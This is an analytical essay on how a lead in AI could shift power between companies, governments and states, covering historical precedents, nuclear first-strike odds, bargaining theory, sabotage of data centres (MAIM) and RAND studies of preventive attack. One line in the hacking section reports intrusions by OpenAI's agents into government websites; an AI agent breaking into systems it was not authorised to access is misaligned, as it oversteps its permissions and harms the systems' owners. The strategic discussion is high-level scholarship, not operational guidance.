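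By the 1970s AT&T had lost its best argument, that telephone service needed a single supplier. Microwave radio let newcomers such as MCI carry long-distance calls without copying AT&T's whole network of wires. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. The Defense Department objected again, but AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and did so on 1 January 1984.

Britain stepped in when the East India Company's failures became the state's problem, first through debt and finally through war. AT&T lost its protection when others could do part of its job. Neither government acted simply because the company was big. An AI leader could likewise lose its government's tolerance after a disaster that the government had to deal with, or once competitors caught up and made it replaceable.

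These precedents are reassuring in that the government eventually won, but it took decades. The takeover of India came 85 years after the Regulating Act, and the break-up of AT&T came 70 years after the Kingsbury Commitment. Both companies changed slowly enough for politicians to learn from their mistakes, but if AI progress sped up tenfold, a government might have only one chance to act.

### State backing and its price abroad

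A leading developer is safest at home when it is useful to the government and open with it. AT&T kept its monopoly for so long partly because the Pentagon defended it, and Anthropic's offers of access and computing power in June could win it similar support. A government that sees a developer's best models early, and trusts the models to follow lawful orders, has little reason to break up the developer or take it over.

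Foreign governments would notice the same closeness and see the developer as an arm of its home government. The East India Company was a private business, but France and India's rulers had good reason to treat its army as a British one. Since June 2026, anyone outside the United States who relies on an American model has known that Washington can cut off their access overnight. Segal warns that if the government oversteps with AI companies, it will erode international trust in American technology.

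A leader could try to satisfy both audiences by supporting rules that bind the government as well as the developer. The California ruling is some evidence that American companies can refuse their government and survive. But in April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's ban while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". A company's independence from its government is likely to be weakest in wartime, when that government's enemies would most need to rely on that independence.

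## What a lead could do against other states

A foreign government that regards an American developer as an arm of Washington has to work out what Washington could do with the developer's systems. It can tolerate the lead if the worst it expects is lost exports, but will find that much harder if the leader might become able to disarm or overthrow it.

Researchers disagree about whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Those who think so usually point to new weapons, hacking, mass persuasion or very fast economic growth, while skeptics usually point to nuclear retaliation.

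### Weapons, hacking and persuasion

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

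Hacking would be the fastest way to use a lead against another state because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hackers could shut down a less advanced military before the leader had built any new weapons. Later, robot factories could build billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War suggests what a technological lead could do to other states without them, but not what it would do to a state that has them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest would be exposed to a leader with far better conventional forces unless a nuclear power protected them.

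The political scientist James Fearon takes the sceptical side in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He accepts that better battlefield technology can win territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan do in Nagorno-Karabakh. But he expects it to work only against non-nuclear states, or over land that a nuclear state doesn't consider vital. He also guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground in view of the defenders' improved sensors.

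Fearon expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has. That could badly weaken a rival government without giving the leader any control over it. Persuasion would be the most powerful tool if it worked perfectly. Fearon concedes that nobody could do much against an AI that quickly persuaded huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted, but he considers this fanciful.

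### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99% of global output. He compares the leader with all other countries combined, whereas the RAND model of economic divergence compared one leader with one follower.

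Large and small economies can grow at the same rate today, which keeps their relative sizes constant. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work. An economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller one has reached only 100. When the larger one reaches 6,000, the smaller one is at about 118, and the larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 98%. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so at best it describes a period before growth runs into physical limits.

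Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three-quarters had the same technology and traded with each other, they would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

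Davidson is most troubled by the objection that other countries would copy the leader. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies and citizens richer.

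He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that a group of countries, such as the United States and its allies, outgrows authoritarian states by extending today's export controls on AI chips. He considers it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world, but still "strikingly plausible".

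A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is more confident, arguing that even a small nation could outgrow the others with a head start of years, or perhaps months, in an intelligence explosion, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson's argument also sets aside military intervention, but other countries would have years of warning from trade statistics, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

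### Why wealth does not defeat a nuclear state

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade, and American pressure hasn't persuaded it to give them up. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one if it cares more about the outcome.

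To escape this limit, a leader would have to remove its rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss how AI might help. The leader could try to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

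Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the engines are so quiet that nuclear submarines have collided underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But the attacker would need to locate every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also jam the sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

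Trucks that carry missiles are a more promising target, because AI is good at tasks like spotting them in large numbers of satellite images. But the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting or building decoy trucks, neither of which requires advanced AI.

Missile defences have less than half an hour to track and destroy warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, possibly among many decoys. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which, by his account, defenders intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. Winter-Levy replies that protecting a small country from much smaller rockets is vastly easier than protecting the United States from a full Russian or Chinese attack. At that rate, three missiles still got through, and they could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads. Fearon adds that a state facing a perfect missile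 shield could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country.

### Why 99% is not enough

According to Patell and Guest, a leader has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can reduce the damage it expects from retaliation below a level it would find disastrous. They report that Coates, in a forthcoming manuscript, considers this unlikely because so many difficult technical conditions would have to hold.

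Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader's first strike disables each one independently with probability p. On average, 300 × (1 − p) warheads survive. The chance that none survives is p³⁰⁰.

| Chance of disabling each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

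An attack that was 99% effective would be exceptional by normal military standards, but the leader would still have a 95% chance of facing retaliation. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarises their view that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the geopolitical stakes.

Missile defence improves the odds that no warhead gets through. If the leader disables 99% of the warheads and intercepts each remaining one with a probability of 80%, an average of 0.6 get through, and the chance that none does rises to about 55%. If the leader disables 99.9% and intercepts with a probability of 90%, that chance would be about 97%. Several good systems could therefore be enough in combination even though no single one would be, but the leader would need all of them to work on the same day.

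In reality the warheads would not survive or fail independently. Suppose the rival keeps all 300 on three submarines, 100 on each, and the leader has a 99% chance of sinking each submarine. On average three warheads still survive, but the chance that none does is now 97% instead of 5%. In the other 3% of cases, at least 100 survive. In the extreme case, a single cyber attack has a 99% chance of disabling every warhead and a 1% chance of disabling none, which would leave the leader facing the whole arsenal.

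Correlated failures can make a first strike more tempting, because they concentrate the danger in a few very bad outcomes. A leader that considered the loss of one city intolerable would much prefer the single cyber attack to 300 independent ones, even though the average number of surviving weapons is the same. A rival can respond by spreading its warheads among submarines, trucks and bunkers that don't share a weakness. This is one reason nuclear states pay for several kinds of weapon.

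No leader could know that its true figure was 99%. It couldn't rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal, so the estimate would have to come from simulations based on incomplete intelligence. If the simulations missed one kind of hidden launcher, they would be wrong about all the launchers of that kind. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's claim to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

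### Whether defenders would have time

Most of the case for nuclear deterrence depends on states countering their rivals' advances. They make submarines quieter as sensors get better, and build decoys as missile defences improve. A country far behind in AI might not respond quickly enough.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then build the sensors, missiles and interceptors for a disarming strike faster than a weaker country could build countermeasures. Winter-Levy mentions an American proposal to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile shield that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. At a tenth of the price, the same shield would cost $17.5 billion a year, and the leader could afford several. Economic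 growth could therefore eventually give the leader a military advantage that wealth alone does not.

OpenAI gives the example of undersea sensing. If AI made progress in this field ten times as fast from 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans its submarines to serve for decades, but by the time its last new Columbia-class submarine entered service, sensing would have advanced more than it would have over the vessel's whole planned working life at the old rate.

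Both of these scenarios assume that the speed-up in research carries over to physical equipment. The leader would still have to manufacture the sensors, place many of them in waters its rival patrols, and train its forces to use them. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, military testing and bureaucracy take far longer to change than technology does. The defender's cheapest measures, such as netting and decoys, take weeks, while designing a quieter submarine would take many years.

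Fearon also objects to arguments that allow AI any power consistent with the laws of physics. Aschenbrenner, for instance, mentions that superintelligence might find a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely. Nobody can rule that out or plan against it, so Fearon thinks it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict a decision that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. On present evidence, Fearon's side of the dispute is stronger if the lead is a few months. Deterrence is far less certain to survive a ten-year lead held by a country with a much larger economy.

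### Winning and winning cheaply

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes a state with a decisive strategic advantage as almost certain to get what it wants from any adversary. Delaney calls the advantage "overwhelming" if the state can also do this while losing almost nothing itself.

In the example above, a leader that disables 297 of 300 warheads could presumably defeat its rival but might lose three cities. Its advantage could be decisive but not overwhelming on Delaney's definition, while on the definition Patell and Guest use, it would not be decisive if the leader considered that loss disastrous. Some of the disagreement about decisive strategic advantage is therefore about how much damage the definition allows. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, likewise requires only that the leader avoid "unacceptable damage", which could allow a few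 warheads through.

Delaney points out that a confrontation with China, even a non-nuclear one, could divert American resources from explosive economic growth and sacrifice the gains from trade. A country whose economy doubled every year would lose a lot by spending even six months on a war. But the same growth would make it easier to rebuild afterwards, and a ruler who cared more about power than prosperity might not be deterred.

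If the leader could win a war only with terrible losses, the weaker country could still protect its most important interests by making clear that it would fight for them, though it would probably have to give way on smaller matters. If the leader could win without losses, the weaker country's survival would depend entirely on the leader's goodwill.

### What AI can hack today

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system. Some of the most alarming results from current AI systems have also involved hacking, such as the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found and the intrusions by OpenAI's agents into government websites.

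Disarming a state would be much harder. Firefox's source code is public, so a model can study it and test attacks on a copy as often as necessary. Government websites are connected to the internet. A nuclear command network is secret, and its operators keep much of it air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks). The American network consists of more than 150 systems. An attacker would have to get into enough of them, stay hidden and disable them at the right moment, without a trial run on the real network. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it might interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack.

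An article in Lawfare notes that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be vulnerable, but cutting those communications might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

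The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a nuclear state without a leading developer of its own could use an open-weight model to search its networks for flaws. That helps only if the state fixes those flaws before the leader's newer model finds others. Published tests can't show how close AI is to being able to disable a nuclear command network, because any government that had tried this on a realistic copy would keep the result secret.

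### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The monopoly helped end the war with Japan, although historians still argue about how much the two bombs contributed to the surrender. It also made it easier for the United States to bring most of its troops home while a much larger Soviet army remained in Europe.

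The American nuclear monopoly won few concessions from the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but it kept the city supplied by flying in food and coal.

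Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute American restraint in these years to ethical and political constraints. Those constraints were real, but the United States also lacked the means to conquer the Soviet Union. It had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later, and a team of specialists needed around two days to assemble each one. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but its army could have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe.

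An AI leader could spread its advantage faster than the United States could spread its nuclear advantage after 1945, because software can be copied in minutes, while plutonium had to be produced slowly in reactors. The leader would still need factories to build any weapons the software designed. Its main rivals would also already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945.

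The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one the following month, after spies inside the American bomb project had helped them build it.

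## When a foreign government would act

A foreign government that fears an AI leader could attack the leader's data centres, but both countries would normally be better off with a deal that avoided a fight. To judge when it would attack, we need to know why such a deal might fail and how the danger of attacking compares with the danger of waiting.

### Why a bargain can fail

War kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, there is therefore a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states may still fight, for two main reasons. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, because each has an incentive to bluff. Or they may agree about who is stronger but be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, which is called a commitment problem.

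Suppose two countries dispute an income of 100 a year that will last ten years. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, and war would cost each side 100. Fighting is then worth 500 to the declining country (60% of 1,000, minus 100) and 300 to the rising one. Any deal that gave the declining country between 500 and 700 over the ten years would leave both better off.

Now suppose that the declining country's chance of victory will drop to 10% next year. It could then expect to win only 90 from a war that cost it 100, so it could no longer credibly threaten to fight, and the rising country could keep all the income from then on. Even if the rising country handed over the full 100 this year, the declining country would do better to attack now. The rising country would be willing to promise further payments, but both sides know that nothing would force it to keep that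 promise.

The speed of the decline is crucial. If the chance of victory fell only to 58% and stayed there, the declining country could take 100 this year and still hold out for at least 422 next year, which together are worth more than the war. A lead in AI that grew over decades would allow this kind of bargaining, but one that became decisive within a year might not.

Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind wars in which each side fears the other will strike first, and behind disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. AI chips also affect future strength, so a country that accepted a limit on its chips in return for a promise of good treatment would be weaker when it needed to enforce the promise.

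In the models of Fearon and Powell, the rising state doesn't start the war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) points out that it has an interest in keeping the peace while its power grows. An AI leader that is pulling away would want to be left alone. But a leader whose followers are about to catch up is in relative decline, even though it is still ahead, and might be tempted to attack them.

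*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's causes apply to a race for superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is the more serious. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries more about misjudgement. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows what anyone else has, and that fast progress in plain view could be safer. Openness would make bluffing harder. But the two countries in the example know all the numbers and fight anyway, because the balance between them is changing so quickly. Fast, visible progress could therefore reduce the risk of misjudgement while making the commitment problem worse.

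### An illustrative threshold

A simple calculation shows what a rival has to weigh. It needs four quantities:

- q, the chance that the lead becomes decisive
- r, the chance that the leader would then use it against the rival
- k, the chance that acting now removes the danger
- c, the cost of acting, as a share of what the rival stands to lose

If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose a share qr of what is at stake. If it acts, it pays c and still faces the danger with probability 1 − k, so it expects to lose c + (1 − k)qr. Acting is better if

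kqr > c

The values below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Situation | q | r | k | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| The leader seems less hostile | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3% |
| The leader's data centres are harder to damage | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| The lead is almost sure to become decisive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

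The rival must also weigh the risk that acting would start a wider war. If a nuclear war would destroy everything the rival wants to protect, the rival in the starting case would accept at most a 7.5% chance of one. It could therefore accept a covert operation with a 1% chance of starting such a war, but not an open missile attack with a 20% chance.

The calculation leaves out that a failed attack would probably make the leader angrier and more willing to use its advantage. Suppose it raised r from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected loss without an attack is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, and the expected loss from the danger that remains after an attack is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 12%. The attack would therefore be worthwhile only if the losses it caused were below 3%, rather than below 7.5%.

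Waiting may also be better than acting now, even if acting now beats never acting. Suppose c is 5% and in a year the rival will know for certain whether the lead will be decisive. Acting today gains it 7.5% − 5% = 2.5% of what is at stake. If it waits, it will have to act in only three out of ten cases, and in each of those it gains 25% − 5% = 20%, for an average of 6%. Waiting is better unless the delay would cut the chance of success from 50% to below about 27%.

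A rival has most reason to act early when it thinks its opportunity is about to disappear. It might expect AI progress to become too fast to interrupt, or the leader to move its computers somewhere safer. A leader that announces a three-year plan to protect its data centres may be safer once the plan is complete but in more danger until then.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that major powers would not let one another win a race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of AI, and the threat of sabotage to deter such bids. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the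 Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishing a state after it attacks, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a state from finishing something it is building, so a MAIM threat has to be carried out in time and has to work. The possible measures range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

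Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gives his own estimate for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

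Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. The result would be 15% if each estimate were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, however, the first two premises are enough for that delay, and the probability that both hold is 42%. The 25% is the chance that both hold and the United States gives in. Both figures leave out the outcome that MAIM's supporters most want, in which the United States never races because it expects sabotage, and China never has to attack. The probability that MAIM matters could therefore be higher than 25%, even if Delaney's three estimates are right.

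MAIM could buy time to make superintelligence safe, but it could also start a nuclear war. Delaney notes that someone who thinks the safety problem is nearly impossible to solve without a long pause might accept a high risk of conflict to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear winter to be catastrophic would not.

### Whether the threat would work

Critics object that there is no clear line for a leader to cross. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI research becomes automated by degrees, and the leader could add computing power in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney replies that vague threats can deter too. NATO has never said exactly when a member would shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. China could also start with minor sabotage to show its limits. That reply works if the leader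 is moving slowly enough for China to signal and get an answer. If AI went from useful to overwhelming in a few months, there might be time for only one or two steps before China had to choose between a major attack and none.

A rival must also be able to see what the leader is doing. Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely through espionage, but he notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models can lead to superintelligence. They could therefore misinterpret what they learn, even if they watch the right laboratory. Public test scores would not help much, since they mostly omit unreleased models. Without a clear picture of the leader's progress, a rival might act too late or attack a project that was never going to succeed.

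Better security at the leader's laboratories makes this problem worse. One policy Delaney lists for people who favour MAIM is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into one another's projects and disrupt them without using missiles. Few governments would knowingly leave their most valuable technology exposed to an opponent. The same weakness would help criminals and smaller states steal it.

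The most serious objection is that an open attack on American soil could escalate to nuclear war. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on them as the start of a larger war. No nuclear power has fought a major direct war with another. Delaney answers that ideas about what is acceptable can change fast, and gives the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. The example shows only that such a change is possible. It is easier to imagine if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan, because an attack on a data centre would then add less to the danger.

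China might also prefer to catch up. In his chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to make better use of them. They may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Sabotage could hurt this strategy by slowing the project China was copying. Delaney points out that a copied model is of limited use to a country with too few chips to run it. Still, as long as Chinese developers are only months behind and could plausibly close the gap, China has a much less risky option than attacking.

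Even a determined attack might fail to stop the leader, because the United States could spread its training across many sites or move it underground. But that would take years and a great deal of money, and the largest data centres are few and hard to hide. An attacker could also claim, truthfully or not, to have tampered with a model, leaving the leader unsure whether to trust it with military work.

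Together, these objections make MAIM much less reliable than nuclear deterrence, but they don't make sabotage unlikely. A government can decide on a deniable cyberattack without agreed red lines, and may do so hoping to gain six months.

### What RAND found

The most systematic study of the danger is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). It identifies factors that make preventive war more likely and applies them to three scenarios in which a state might give in to pressure to attack. The study relies on reasoned judgement informed by political science. It does not estimate probabilities from data, and there has been no past AGI race to provide such data.

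*Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) lists the four factors: what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These correspond roughly to q, k, c and r. The last factor includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's later version of the study, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

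The second finding differs from most discussion of MAIM, in which the follower attacks the leader. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, so it has less reason to doubt that a rival's version would be powerful. It may also have better weapons and defences, which would raise its chance of success and reduce the damage from retaliation. A follower would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast of how powerful AGI would be. A leader could therefore use force to try to preserve its lead, and followers have to consider this when they decide how long to wait.

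According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, as most technologies have, followers will feel they have time. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders how powerful AI could become might help them prepare but might also persuade them to attack.

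A RAND exercise gives some support to the idea that beliefs drive a government's response. Participants were asked to advise the American government on how to react to the arrival of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants didn't have to live with the consequences, so the exercise is better evidence of which arguments would come up in a real crisis than of which would prevail.

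Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so he thinks neither an attack nor a frantic arms race makes sense. In terms of the threshold, q is close to zero for any country with a secure nuclear arsenal. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could start a war to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

### China's bomb and Iraq's reactor

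Governments have faced similar decisions over nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States had a huge arsenal and China was close to building its first bomb. That July, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wasn't interested. American officials also examined options that ranged from covert sabotage to air strikes.

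Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He expected China to have few weapons for a long time, to be cautious with them, and to gain little real power over its neighbours. He thought an attack would probably only delay the programme and would do serious political damage. The United States also couldn't be sure it had found all the important sites. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would reconsider attacking the nuclear sites if fighting broke out for other reasons.

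China tested its bomb on 16 October, and American officials turned out to have been right to doubt their information. Analysts had expected the bomb to contain plutonium, but the Chinese had used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might not have prevented the test.

Israel made the opposite choice in 1981. On 7 June, its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-designed reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make nuclear bombs to attack Israel. His government also thought the reactor would start operating within months, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

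Israel faced few consequences for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to open a second front. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft by a few months. Iraq then started a much larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one.

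The two decisions fit the threshold well. American officials thought a Chinese bomb would change little, doubted that an attack would work and feared a wider war. Israeli leaders thought an Iraqi bomb could end their country, knew exactly where the reactor was and expected weak retaliation. The prospect of losing a low-risk opportunity also helped set the date of the Israeli strike. But a formula with four adjustable quantities can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact, so these two cases illustrate it but don't confirm it.

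Osirak also shows that k has to measure more than the chance of hitting the target. Israel destroyed the reactor, but Iraq kept its scientists and its ambition. An attack on an AI data centre would likewise leave the leader with its researchers, its methods and probably copies of its models. The attack would gain some time, which is valuable only if the attacker can use it to catch up or negotiate.

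In both cases, the state considering an attack was the stronger one, or at least faced an opponent without nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on the American AI industry would be very different. Mueller mentions a closer parallel, Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Washington had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japan's reserves would last less than two years. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but they expected to be even weaker if they waited.

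Export controls on AI chips could have an effect similar to that of the oil embargo on Japan, because they make it harder for a follower to believe that it will catch up. The comparison is imperfect, since Japan's navy couldn't sail without oil, whereas China's armed forces can operate without the best AI chips, and China makes chips of its own. But a leader that wants its rivals to wait should be careful not to convince them that they will never catch up.

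### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into three approaches, each of which changes a different part of the threshold. A leader can protect its AI industry, which lowers k, or threaten retaliation, which raises c. It can also reassure its rivals, which lowers r, though this depends on what it can credibly promise.

Protection includes stronger defences, concealment, and spare capacity that would let work continue after an attack. In April 2026, RAND proposed a strategy along these lines called AGI Rideout. It aims to make the American AI industry resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

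The leader has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can then look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if trying is expensive. An invasion is always expensive, but a cyberattack may cost so little that a state would try it even with a 2% chance of success.

Retaliation has the opposite weakness. The threat of it is more convincing against a large and obvious attack, such as a missile strike, which almost nobody could carry out anonymously, than against small attacks that look like accidents or crimes. A threat to respond in kind may also fail, because a follower that expects to lose the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's. The leader would have to threaten something the follower values more, and persuade the follower that it would risk a war over a damaged data centre.

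A foreign government trying to prevent a developer's dominance would most likely make repeated small, covert attacks. A large attack would do more damage but invite retaliation. Small attacks avoid retaliation, and although they seldom end a lead, a series of them could delay the leader by a few months, which is about as long as the leads that matter at present.

### Responses short of an attack

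A rival that finds an attack too dangerous can reduce the threat in other ways, and espionage is one of the cheapest. Through spying, the rival can learn how far ahead the leader is, which makes a mistaken attack less likely, and it may obtain the methods or trained models it needs to keep up. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the leading companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run the systems.

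Theft can make a lead easier for rivals to tolerate, because the lead is less likely to last. If a leader prevented all theft, its models would be harder to copy, but rivals would have to rely on sabotage or arms to protect themselves. A leader still has reason to guard against theft, since the thieves could include governments that would use the models recklessly. But tighter security strains relations with rivals, which a leader could partly offset by telling them more about its intentions.

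Countries can also withhold what the leader needs. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into chipmaking equipment and many other products. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on them, with case-by-case review for some uses in advanced chips and military AI. After a truce with Washington, it suspended the controls for a year. The speed of that truce suggests the threat put some pressure on Washington. A long embargo, though, would hurt China's own exporters and encourage other countries to open mines and refineries.

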